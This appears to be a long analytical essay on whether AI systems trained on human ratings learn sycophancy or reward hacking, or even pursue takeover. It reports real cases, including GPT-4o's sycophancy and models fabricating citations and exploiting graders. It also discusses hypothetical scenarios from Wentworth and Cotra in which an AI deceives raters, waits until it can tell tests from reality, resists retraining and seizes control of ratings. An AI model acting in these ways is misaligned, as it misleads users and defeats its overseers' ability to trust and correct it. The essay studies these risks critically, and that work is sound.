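On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

In a short notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It gave more detail on 2 May 2025 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on a weighted mix of reward signals for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

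An example shows how a new signal can do this. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and user votes score the flattering answer 2 points above the candid one. If user votes have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the candid answer leads by (1 − w) − 2w = 1 − 3w. It scores higher than the flattering answer when w is 30%, but lower when w is 35%. A small change in the weights can reverse which answer training rewards, even if neither signal changes.

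Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, mostly in tone and style. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April, it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

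The trial could not have settled the question, because one of its measures, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, was the same kind of data used for the new reward.

The episode is weaker evidence about causes, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and neither account compares training runs with and without the new signal. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations can worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happens broadly. User votes probably contributed to the sycophancy, but it is unknown by how much.

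### How strongly ratings favour agreement

Raters' preference for agreement may be weaker than the GPT-4o episode suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used a language model to grade how far each response in three sets of human preference data agreed with the user. In Anthropic's data, raters preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a data set collected in five countries to capture diverse values.

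Much of this preference was for agreement with true claims. When users made unjustified moral or interpersonal claims, the results varied by data set. Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple account that raters generally reward flattery. The results depend heavily on who votes and what they think they are judging.

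A weak preference can still have a large effect after optimisation. The more agreeable response won 59% of the comparisons in Anthropic's data, excluding ties, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.35 under the Bradley–Terry model. If a model starts out giving the more agreeable of two answers 20% of the time, the formula in the previous section implies that it ends up doing so 90% of the time with a penalty τ of 0.1, but only 26% of the time with τ at 1. This calculation assumes that the two answers differ only in how agreeable they are, which is rarely true.

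Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they trained a model, though they used an AI judge instead of human votes. They selected values such as supportiveness and empathy because an AI judge told to reward them was likely to favour sycophancy. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model under grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often when the instructions emphasised the value. Among randomly chosen values, some raised this rate and others lowered it.

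Sycophancy can increase without further training. Across 14 existing models, placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. So if sycophancy rises after an update that changes both memory and training, we can't attribute the rise to training alone.

### Invented citations

Citations can be checked independently by looking up whether the cited work exists. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to open models at several stages of training. A language model with web search then looked up the works the models cited.

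Models trained only to predict text invented citations at a rate of 4.8%. The rate was 56.7% after post-training, which includes imitation of good answers and, for some models, preference training or reinforcement learning. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in post-trained models but not in models trained only to predict text. Asking for a longer answer did not have the same effect, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. Naboulsi also built an artificial rater that used only surface features of citations and never checked whether the cited works existed. It preferred the post-trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

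This is what one would expect if raters had rewarded citations without opening them, but Naboulsi concludes only that reward hacking is possible. Contrary to one registered prediction, fabrication did not rise most on the questions where inventing a source was most tempting. A simpler explanation is that post-training teaches models to do what users ask, so a model asked for sources it doesn't know may make them up. Deciding between the two explanations would take training runs that differ only in whether the reward checks that the sources exist, and Naboulsi did not train any models. Some of the measured fabrication rates are also too high, because the checker sometimes failed to find real works when its web search worked badly.

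### Human judgment and automatic tests

There is much more evidence of models exploiting automatic scoring than of models exploiting people. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collected 26 anecdotes of unexpected behaviour, including an agent that sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to fake success. They chose the cases for being surprising, so the collection shows how varied such behaviour is but not how common. Naboulsi, Zhong and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 benchmark tasks with automatic checks and found 16% of them exploitable.

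Naboulsi also describes an experiment by Qi and colleagues (2026), who trained a frontier-scale model in 80 exploitable environments. The model then misbehaved in situations far from those environments, and in 27% of episodes its reasoning showed signs of trying to please the grader. It still scored about as well as before on many standard alignment tests. But the researchers had picked the environments for their flaws, and they trained the model on tasks, not on people's preferences.

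Such results support the general idea that optimisation finds flaws in whatever produces the score. They don't show that it finds the flaws in human judgment, because a loophole in a program may not fool a person. Programs are also easier to fix, since developers can close the loopholes they find, whereas raters will go on misjudging depth or trusting statistics. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment connects the two kinds of evidence, because its reward was an automatic test modelled on people's habits, and the programs that exploited the test also fooled people.

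The third premise held in these cases under either of two conditions. Models learned to exploit mistakes when honest work could not earn a good rating, as with the missing passages and the failed bookings, or when the rater preferred the worse answer, as with flattery. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the passages, correct answers could earn a high reward, and training made the model more accurate. How often optimisation favours errors therefore depends on how often models face tasks that they can't do well and raters can't check.

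These cases give little evidence of how severe the problem could become. The models gave false, flattering or dangerous replies, some of which could have hurt people who followed them, but none gained lasting power over its evaluators. Wen and colleagues used one model size and did not compare more and less skilled evaluators. Williams and colleagues saw similar behaviour in models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, where slower and subtler manipulation might work, but the training was too unstable to produce more harm than one or two steps had. A better training method might produce more harm, and nobody has yet measured how severely a much more capable model would exploit evaluators' mistakes.

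## Whether maximising human ratings would be lethal

The models in these experiments did no harm beyond misleading people about reading passages, programs and flight bookings. In item 20, Yudkowsky says that a system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximised human ratings would kill the people who gave them, but he doesn't describe how there. Eli Tyre asked about this in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, and John Wentworth answered with some scenarios.

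### What a perfect maximiser might do

Wentworth assumes that training has produced a capable AI that aims for high ratings, and that developers then deploy it with far more power than it had in training. Its behaviour after deployment depends on what it counts as a rating.

An AI trained to maximise human ratings may have learned that ratings come from a hypothetical person who looks at a few snapshots of the world and gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The AI would then perfect whatever a camera would record at those particular places and times. It would treat everything outside the pictures, including nearly all people, only as material for doing so.

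If the AI aims for the approval of the actual raters in their building, it could lock them into mechanical suits that make their fingers press the thumbs-up button. If it aims for the record in the ratings database, it could take over the software and fill the database with thumbs-up. Wentworth thinks the second case would be better for us, although the AI might go on to cover the universe with copies of the database.

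Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers behind the diamond-in-the-vault problem, described similar possibilities in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022). Cotra imagines a company that uses human feedback on many kinds of task to train a model called Alex, until copies of Alex can do advanced scientific research on their own. If Alex aims to maximise the ratings that are recorded, it would eventually seize the data centre. If it aims to maximise the ratings that people enter, it would take those people hostage. If it aims to make people believe its work is good, it would control everything they see of that work, or alter their beliefs with drugs or brain surgery.

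All these plans include a defence against people, who could otherwise undo them. Suppose seizing control earns the highest possible reward, 1, a failed attempt earns 0, and raters give 0.9 on average. An AI that cares only about reward will make the attempt once its chance of success exceeds 90%. Cotra points out that raters can't remove this incentive by always giving 1, because training improves the AI's work only if better work earns more than worse work.

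Only the snapshots are a clear case of item 20. In that scenario, the judge is free and honest, and the AI exploits the judge's systematic mistake of assuming that a good picture means a good world. With the suits and the database, the AI overrides the raters' judgment. That is the danger in item 18, and it would exist even if the raters never made a mistake. Rating errors still matter to those scenarios, because Wentworth and Cotra both think such errors lead an AI to aim for ratings.

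### Penalties in simulation

Tyre objected that developers would penalise such behaviour during training. They could put the AI in a simulation, give it a chance to force simulated raters into suits, and rate it terribly if it did. If the AI did the same after deployment, the training would not have worked at all.

Wentworth replied that the penalty could change the AI's behaviour in simulation and still fail to prevent the disaster. An AI that understands its own training knows that real people outside the simulation are rating it. It refrains from forcing the simulated raters to give it good ratings because it expects the real ones to rate that badly, and training reinforces this reasoning. After deployment, it can force the real raters to give it excellent ratings. The AI follows the same rule throughout and doesn't need to deceive anyone about its aims or plan beyond the current task.

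This reply assumes that the AI can tell a simulation from the real world. If the penalty for getting caught in a simulation is 100 times the gain from succeeding in reality, the AI refrains unless it is about 99% sure the situation is real. Heavy penalties could therefore deter a system that stays uncertain, but Cotra expects a capable model to get good at estimating whether it is in a test. Developers also can't safely stage the test that matters most, because it would require a situation in which humanity really was vulnerable.

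Tyre still thought that an early aversion to hurting people might persist, and that the AI might protect this aversion by acting like a perfect maximiser of ratings until deployment. It would then hack the ratings without hurting the raters. Tyre called this scenario bizarre, but if it is possible, an AI's behaviour in training could conceal better motives as well as worse ones.

### Why errors favour playing to the raters

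Cotra's main argument is that training could produce an AI that aims for high ratings. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex, Cotra's hypothetical AI, in the 1400s, Alex would have earned higher ratings by hiding evidence that the Earth goes round the Sun. Cotra thinks that a modern company's raters would have similar blind spots, and that Alex would know enough about its training and human psychology to find them.

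Suppose raters reward the honest answer in 99 cases out of 100 and a falsehood in the other. A model that is always honest scores 0.99 on average, and a model that gives raters whatever they reward scores 1. Cotra calls the second strategy "playing the training game". If better raters make only one mistake in 10,000 cases, the gap shrinks to 0.0001, but the honest model still scores lower.

On this view, ordinary safety measures change which strategies the model learns, but it still ends up outmanoeuvring people. More thoughtful raters give the model an incentive to find the mistakes that thoughtful people make, and penalties for bad behaviour encourage it to avoid whatever people could later discover. If the company catches Alex in a failed attempt to seize power and penalises it, training favours a version of Alex that waits for a better opportunity. Meanwhile, the model's everyday behaviour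 improves, and the company has good commercial reasons to deploy it.

After deployment, many copies of Alex do research faster than people can follow. People can no longer judge individual decisions, so they reward broad results such as rising profits. At some point, seizing control brings Alex more reward than continuing to please them. Cotra thinks Alex would probably do the same if it had other motives, because its interests would be safer if humans could not retrain it.

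An Alex that wanted to help people might be an exception. But to keep that motive through training, it would have had to mislead raters whenever doing so raised its ratings, just as an Alex with any other motive would. The ratings would therefore not favour the wish to help over other motives. Cotra thinks such a wish could survive, but doesn't expect it to.

Cotra concludes that a takeover is more likely than not under three assumptions: companies race to build the most powerful models they can, human feedback on varied tasks is enough to build models that transform science, and companies take only basic precautions. Cotra uses the assumptions about racing and precautions to make the question clearer and doesn't claim they are true.

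The weakest step in the argument is from the claim that a strategy earns slightly more to the claim that training will find it. An advantage of 0.0001 is a weak training signal. In the weak-to-strong experiments described earlier, student models often failed to copy errors that were hard for them to predict. Cotra accepts that training may fall short of the optimum in many ways, but thinks it would be reckless to assume that it will fall short in the way that suits us.

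### Measures that improve while other things decay

Maximising ratings could also do great harm even if no single AI tries to seize control. Wentworth begins with mild optimisation, which he doesn't claim would cause extinction. People report different levels of happiness during an activity than when they predict or remember it. Wentworth recalls a theme park where queues took up 95% of the time but only about 30% of his memories. A park that optimised for ratings given after the visit would have good reason to improve the rides but little reason to shorten the queues. He thinks the modern economy already does something like this, and leaves people visibly well off but often not very happy.

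Paul Christiano described a more serious version in *What failure looks like* (2019). Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep those that work. Trial and error doesn't help Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, because nobody can quickly measure whether her election would bring about the society he wants. Machine learning makes measurable goals much easier to reach, which widens the gap between them and goals that are hard to measure.

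One of his examples is reported crime. Suppose a city has 125 crimes a month and residents report 80% of them, which makes 100 reports. An automated police system then discourages complaints until residents report only 40%. If crimes rise to 150 a month, reports fall to 60. The official figure has fallen by 40% while crime has risen by 20%.

Part of the trouble is that people often approve of things for what they expect them to lead to. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix people's real goals with their beliefs about how to achieve them. Raters might approve of an adviser who recommends regular medical check-ups, since check-ups usually help. A system that learned to value check-ups for their own sake would recommend them even to people they harm.

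At first, people notice such failures and correct the measures. Christiano expects this to become too difficult as the systems grow more complex, so people will hand the job to AI, which again works by trial and error towards something measurable. AI also takes over the checks on AI systems, and training puts the same pressures on the AIs that do the checking. Wentworth adds that an AI that pursues ratings might build successors with the same aim, in which case the flaws would persist even if developers replaced every individual system.

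Reversing course also gets harder. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano compared the situation to delegating work to 100 billion employees. Once they do almost everything in the world and are collectively much more powerful than humans, they can stop anyone who tries to undo the change.

In this scenario, people get richer for a while and argue over whether anything is wrong, and they may never all agree that something is. They lose their influence over the future, but they don't necessarily die. The second part of Christiano's essay describes a more violent ending, in which AIs that seek influence stop cooperating during a crisis. That ending doesn't require rating errors, because an AI that wants influence has a reason to perform well in training under almost any measure.

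The slow and fast scenarios may differ mainly in how far optimisation goes. Donald Hobson, commenting on Sam Clarke's *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (2020), saw no sharp line between a police AI that improves education or reduces lead pollution and one that rewires people's brains. He thought most goals that are easy to measure would lead to something as extreme as Wentworth's databases if optimised hard enough. Christiano's slow scenario doesn't require such strong optimisation, which makes it more plausible but less deadly.

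### Whether training produces a system that wants high ratings

Tyre's first reason for doubting that maximising human ratings would be lethal was that RLHF rewards a mixture of what looks good and what is good. The AI should therefore come to care to some extent about what is good, which would weigh against seizing the world to fool a few sensors.

Even a little concern for people's welfare might be enough to stop an AI from forcing its raters to approve. Suppose an AI gives approval a weight of 1 and welfare a weight of w, and honest work already gets 99% of the possible approval. Forcing the raters would gain the last 0.01 of approval but reduce welfare from 1 to 0, so the AI rejects the plan if w is more than 0.01. A perfect maximiser of ratings accepts it, because it has no reason to stop at 99%.

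The example generously assumes that the AI's idea of welfare is sound enough to exclude people in mechanical suits, and that the AI faces only this one choice. If the raters will retrain the AI or shut it down unless it forces them, the approval at stake is much larger than 0.01. Wentworth also expects rating errors to erode the mixture during training.

Alex Turner made a more fundamental objection in 2022, arguing that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it rather than giving a system a goal. Suppose a person rewards a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot gets better at recognising rubbish, picking it up and finding the bin, perhaps without ever considering reward. If it later discovers that pressing a button would produce the reward directly, nothing in its history gives it a reason to press the button. It even has a reason not to, because the reward would train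 it to press buttons and less rubbish would reach the bin. People avoid addictive drugs for similar reasons.

Turner added that selecting for something doesn't guarantee a system that wants it. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, yet few people make that their main aim. Tyre drew a more mixed lesson from evolution, because it did make people care about status. People pursue status in careers that didn't exist when the drive evolved, so selection can sometimes instil an abstract aim that carries over to new circumstances.

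Christiano replied to Turner that when a system understands the world well, choosing actions for their expected reward tends to get more reward than trying to complete the task, so training should find that policy over time. He did not think this would take unusual exploration, because whenever the reward is imperfect, the intended behaviour already differs from the behaviour that gets the most reward. Rating errors make the reward imperfect in this way.

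Turner answered that an AI can influence its own training. An agent that likes raspberries might avoid a maze with a more highly rewarded blueberry, because it foresees that getting the blueberry would change its tastes. Another commenter objected that an agent able to foresee this could also foresee the larger reward and would go for the blueberry. This objection clearly holds only if the agent already wants reward, which is the point in dispute.

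In 2025, Turner conceded part of the objection. He had not appreciated that a language model can already think about reward when reinforcement learning starts, because it has read about reward in pretraining. RLHF may well reinforce those thoughts. Turner now considers the question empirical.

Even if he is right that reward only shapes habits, rating errors can shape bad ones. According to *Reward Function Design*, a reward function will miss misbehaviour that is sneaky enough, and the AI will come to feel that such behaviour is good. The AI could then end up liking deceiving people, whether or not it cares about ratings. This is a reason to worry about flawed feedback, but the claim in item 20 is about which behaviour would get the highest ratings.

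A system might also lack any general drive to search for the best outcome. Tyre observed that people who care about their friends do fairly well compared with people who constantly calculate their own advantage, partly because the calculating takes so much effort. An AI made up of similar rules of thumb might never consider putting its raters in suits. A larger AI could calculate more, though Tyre noted that some problems would still take too much computation to solve that way.

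Wentworth thought the answer might depend on when an AI becomes powerful. If it becomes powerful during training, further training could replace its rules of thumb with planning. If it becomes powerful after deployment, perhaps because somebody finds a better way to prompt it, it may still be a mix of habits and planning, like a person. Rules of thumb don't guarantee safety either, because they can be as narrow as the earlier rule against stabbing people with one particular knife.

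Some of the disagreement comes from people having different kinds of AI systems in mind. One commenter on the dialogue found Turner's arguments convincing for systems trained like ChatGPT, by imitation followed by feedback on individual outputs, but not for systems that discover large amounts of new information and act on it.

### The conditional claim and the forecast

Christiano accepts much of item 20 but doesn't share Yudkowsky's confidence about the outcome. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a response to *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that there is probably no physical reward function he would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to optimise as hard as possible. He is more hopeful about reward functions that get smarter along with the AI. He also repeated his earlier point that imperfect labels favour a model of the process that produced them.

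But he agreed with Turner that training an AI on a reward does not generally make it want the reward. This is only partly reassuring, because he thinks many other motives would also lead a capable AI to perform well in training to keep its influence.

Christiano is less pessimistic about what careful training could achieve. He thinks animal breeding, in which people choose the traits they want, is a better analogy for it than natural selection. He expects that humans bred to be friendly and willing to accept correction would have those traits across the present range of human behaviour. The method might fail only far beyond present human abilities. He also expects developers to keep training AIs as their intelligence gradually increases, so they would not have to make a single leap from weak systems to overwhelmingly strong ones, and he thinks they can learn from failures along the way.

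Turner does not dispute the conditional claim either. He agrees that AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that maximises reward, would kill people and then secure its reward forever, except in special cases such as a reward that never changes. But he doesn't think real training leads to anything like AIXI. Christiano, Turner and Yudkowsky therefore largely agree about what a perfect reward maximiser would do, but disagree about which systems training will produce.

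Rating errors alone don't show that maximising human ratings would be lethal. The theorem about heavy-tailed errors implies only that extreme optimisation brings no benefit. For the result to be lethal, living, independent people must also prevent the AI from getting the highest rating. That is plausible for an AI that tries to maximise ratings far into the future and has the power to secure them. It is less clear for a chatbot that tries to maximise only the rating an average reader would give its current reply. The chatbot would write something extraordinarily appealing, and whether that killed anyone would depend on what it persuaded people to do.

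Item 20 is probably right about an AI with a long-lasting aim and enough power. As a forecast about real systems, it also depends on Wentworth's and Cotra's claim that training will produce AIs that keep pursuing ratings after they no longer need their raters' cooperation. Rating errors make this more likely, but nobody has shown that it is the usual result. The evidence from recent systems is mixed. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face, mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer. It also reports that some agents risked their own scores to help the others, which an AI that cared only about its own score would not do.

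Yudkowsky has since emphasised a different danger, that an AI will want something other than what its training rewarded. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, the chapter on what AIs will want is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". Its online companion, *Resources for Chapter 4*, lists among the chapter's questions why an AI trained to be helpful would want the wrong things. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. In item 20, by contrast, the AI wants exactly what its training rewarded. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, real systems will probably never fail in that way, because they will have acquired some other goal first.

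## Finding rating errors and retraining

If raters' errors are as regular as claimed in item 20, developers might be able to correct them. They could describe the errors and subtract them from the ratings before training. Or they could deploy a model, notice its faults, fix them and train again. Both approaches need information that the ratings don't contain.

### Subtracting errors from the score

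In an earlier example, raters' trust in a confident tone raised the score of a wrong answer by 1.35 points. A developer who knew this could subtract 1.35 from the score of every confidently worded answer. Length allows a similar correction. The developer fits a reward model of the form

score = quality + w × length

to the votes, and drops the length term before training the policy. Suppose raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 62% of the time when it has 100 extra words. Then w is ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49 per 100 words, and an answer with 300 extra words loses about 1.5 points. Headings, bullet points and bold type can each have a term of their own.

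The votes show that raters favour longer answers, but not why. If part of the effect comes from detail that readers wanted, subtracting the whole effect penalises useful detail. To find out how much to subtract, someone has to check which answers are padded.

A correction also covers only the features the developer listed. In the work on direct preference optimisation described earlier, correcting for length did not remove overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

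Even a good estimate may not be good enough, because optimisation magnifies any remaining error. If the developer subtracts 1.20 instead of 1.35, confident wording keeps an advantage of 0.15. With a penalty τ of 0.1, a model that used confident wording for 20% of its wrong answers would end up using it for 53% of them. Without any correction, the figure would be nearly 100%.

### Why votes can't separate preferences from errors

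These corrections assume that the developer knows which part of a rating is error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't establish this, because any behaviour is compatible with any preferences, given a suitable account of the person's errors.

In the example of the two answers about a drug dose, 70 of 100 raters choose the confident wrong answer over the hedged right one. The reward model predicts that vote if it scores the wrong answer 0.85 higher than the right one. But that gap could be the sum of a preference and an error, and many combinations of the two add up to 0.85.

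| What raters might want | How they might err | Preference for the wrong answer | Effect of error | Predicted vote for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right dose | A confident tone misleads them | −2.00 | +2.85 | 70% |
| A confident tone | They don't | +0.85 | 0 | 70% |
| Nothing in particular | They pick confident answers out of habit | 0 | +0.85 | 70% |
| The right dose | They tend to pick whichever answer they like less | −0.85 | reverses the sign | 70% |

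Even a million more votes would not be evidence for any row over the others. Ordinary RLHF in effect assumes the second row, because it treats votes as preferences plus random noise.

In the general version, a person has a reward function R, which says how much they value each action in each situation, and a "planner" p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the observed behaviour π if p(R) = π. For any R, one can choose a planner that ignores its input and always produces π, so that the pair fits. This proves that behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, even for an observer who knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

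Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever an AI does in this state of ignorance, there is some reward function that fits the behaviour and under which the AI's loss is at least half the worst possible.

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help here. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But given a program for the behaviour, a few extra lines turn it into any of three absurd explanations:

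- The person wants nothing and acts this way regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, at every moment, and never errs.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always picks the worst option.

All three are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be. A sensible explanation probably takes longer to state, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, it has to include the fact that an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is more complex, but they don't prove it. They do prove that simplicity can't be used to distinguish a reward function from its exact opposite, because changing one into the other takes only two minus signs, one on the reward function and one on the planner.

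Yudkowsky's claim that raters' errors have a short description is compatible with the theorem. An error such as "they trust a confident tone" may be easy to describe to someone who already knows what the raters want, but the theorem is about a system that has to work out both the errors and the preferences from the votes.

Looking at how people reach their decisions might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Alice has a very strong hand that only one pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been playing confidently. Alice calls instead of folding. She may want the money and be going by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the two cards. These aims are opposites but lead to the same decision. If Alice's reasoning were a program, one could check whether she calls when her estimated chance of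 winning is above 50% or below it, but one would first have to know that a particular number in the program is that estimate. For a human, that means interpreting the brain.

### Which extra assumptions are enough

Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* presents the same result more informally. One commenter thought ordinary behaviour was enough to rule out the absurd explanations. That morning, the commenter had used a kitchen knife to make a sandwich, though they could have stabbed themselves instead. By this reasoning, if people always did the opposite of what they want, the commenter must have wanted to be stabbed.

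Armstrong replied that any one explanation is easy to reject, but a vast number remain, many of them simpler than the right one. He said that supplying enough examples to exclude them all would mean writing out a person's preferences by hand. The reader was not convinced, arguing that each simple test removes a large group of harmful explanations at once. Armstrong agreed that learning people's preferences should be possible with more assumptions, and he was trying to make it work. But he thought nobody had yet specified those assumptions in enough detail.

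How much detail developers need depends on the question. Almost nobody would dispute that someone who asks for a drug dose wants the right one. This assumption rules out the second and third rows of the table, and assuming that raters don't deliberately vote against their own wishes rules out the fourth. But it's much harder to say what someone wants when they ask a chatbot whether they were right in a quarrel with their sister.

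Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" and think people must share many of them, since we often agree about who is being irrational. One candidate is the earlier test, that a vote is a mistake if the rater would change it after seeing what they had missed. Nobody can deduce this test from the votes, but developers who adopt it know to also collect second votes from raters who have seen what they missed.

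Second votes can be unstable too. In a 1974 study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles. Some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one of the answers. So when a developer shows raters the evidence, the way it is presented also influences them.

### Learning a person's biases

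Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested what a learning system can do with some extra help. They also show why assuming the wrong bias is dangerous, using the example of a student who underestimates how long a paper will take. The student expects it to take two weeks, starts a month early, loses sleep over it and still misses the deadline. A system that wrongly assumes the student overvalues short-term pleasure may conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so the student can write it again.

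In the experiments, simulated people moved around small maps in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One kind planned perfectly, and the others each had one of five biases, such as looking only a few steps ahead or overestimating the chance that a move would succeed. Each kind also had a version that made random errors. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate how these people turned rewards into movements, and used it to infer the rewards the people were pursuing on maps where the rewards were hidden. The score was the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred rewards.

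One version of the system, first trained on 7,000 examples with known rewards, scored 89.5% on average. Another version, which had no known rewards, started from the assumption that people plan almost perfectly, then adjusted it, and scored about 86%. Without either kind of help, the system scored between −4% and 3%. The same network scored 67% with a fixed assumption of perfect planning and 80% with an assumption that people make only random errors.

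Learning the biases therefore worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network was only an approximate planner. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact calculation for simulated people who planned perfectly, the score rose from about 87% to 98%. They concluded that the approximation lowered the score more than learning the biases raised it.

The full results are more mixed. For each of the five biases, the exact calculation, which assumed perfect planning, beat the network that had known rewards, as long as the simulated people made no random errors. But it scored as low as 9% for some who did make random errors, and it averaged only 72% over all twelve kinds of simulated people.

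In RLHF, a question whose answer the developer has checked can serve as the known reward. The experiments suggest that a system can learn raters' errors from such questions and correct for them on other questions, if raters make the same errors there. Shah and colleagues call the corresponding assumption in their work very strong, because people probably have different biases on different tasks. For example, a rater may trust medical answers too much and legal answers too little. Shah and colleagues also did not test real people.

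### Giving suspect votes less weight

Developers can also get outside knowledge from a language model that has read about human biases. Horter and colleagues, whose simulated raters fell for puzzles like the one about Linda the bank teller, had a language model estimate the probability D that each vote reflected a cognitive bias. They then gave each vote its own rationality parameter:

β = σ(k(θ − D)).

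Here θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls.

Separate β values can let a minority of votes outweigh the majority, which a single positive β for everyone can't do. Suppose three biased votes each get a β of 0.1 and one correct vote gets 0.9. If the two answers start with equal scores, the biased votes push the reward model towards the wrong answer with a combined strength of 0.3, while the correct vote pushes it towards the right answer with a strength of 0.9.

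With three biased votes for every correct one, a model trained in the usual way gave the correct answer 1.8% of the time, and a model trained with adjusted weights gave it 67.6% of the time. The model had scored 42.4% before either kind of training, so with adjusted weights it learned something useful from mostly wrong data. It still scored 53.5% with adjusted weights when the ratio was five to one.

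The gains depended almost entirely on whether the judge could recognise the bias. Horter and colleagues tested 29 kinds of bias, and accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 that the judge identified more than 85% of the time. For the four on which the judge was close to guessing, accuracy rose by at most one point. The method also needed some labelled examples. The researchers used 20 of each bias to detect verdicts that ran in the wrong direction, and further examples to choose k and θ.

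Psychologists had already named and described the kinds of bias in the test. A language model may help find such errors in millions of votes, which is more than any team of people could check. But it is much less likely to flag a false belief that is common throughout its training text.

Correcting votes also means overruling the people who cast them. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism and defend their method only for biases that psychologists have long studied. Armstrong and Mindermann describe how the same reasoning could lead an AI that models a person as irrational to take decisions away from them, because doing so would better serve the person's supposed preferences.

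### The case for learning from failures

Developers may not need a theory of rater error if they can spot bad outputs and retrain the model to avoid them. People have improved most technologies by finding and fixing faults, and developers now improve chatbots the same way.

Yudkowsky objects that at some point developers will run an AI that can kill everyone, and that they have to get alignment right on that first critical try. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano agrees, but argues that developers can still learn from earlier attempts, and says Yudkowsky often conflates having to succeed on the first critical try with being unable to learn beforehand. Researchers can build and study small models of alignment failures, and can even study in advance whether AIs behave well only to deceive their developers. Christiano also thinks that checking work is much easier than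 producing it in almost every field of research, so people should be able to recognise many good solutions that they couldn't have found.

His earlier point about continuous training also matters here. If developers keep training as the AI improves, each new error in the ratings should first appear in a system only slightly more capable than the previous one.

Several members of DeepMind's alignment team took a similar view in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. Two mostly agreed that there will be a first critical try but called the point misleading, for the reason Christiano gave. Others expected that researchers could create safe examples of problems that would naturally appear only in dangerous systems. One asked why developers would rely on good behaviour carrying over from safe conditions to dangerous ones, when they could also train for what they want in the dangerous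 conditions.

Training in the new conditions helps only if the ratings there are reliable, and raters are likely to make more errors on harder tasks. In the comments on item 20 described earlier, one member hoped for oversight smarter than the model, and another was unsure about self-correction. For oversight to stay ahead, raters have to improve as fast as the model does, though they don't have to be perfect, and neither member explained how to achieve this.

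Christiano concedes that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it before it's too late. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions, but not much harder scientifically. Companies could learn from failures, but they would be free to ignore them.

### Errors that nobody notices

John Wentworth objected that many failures provide no information because nobody recognises them as failures. He was writing as the pessimist in the discussion of Davis's dialogue. The optimist had said that the cycle of testing and fixing hadn't failed yet, and Wentworth asked how anyone would know. Such a cycle usually breaks down because people don't see the problem or misunderstand it, and then nobody works on it.

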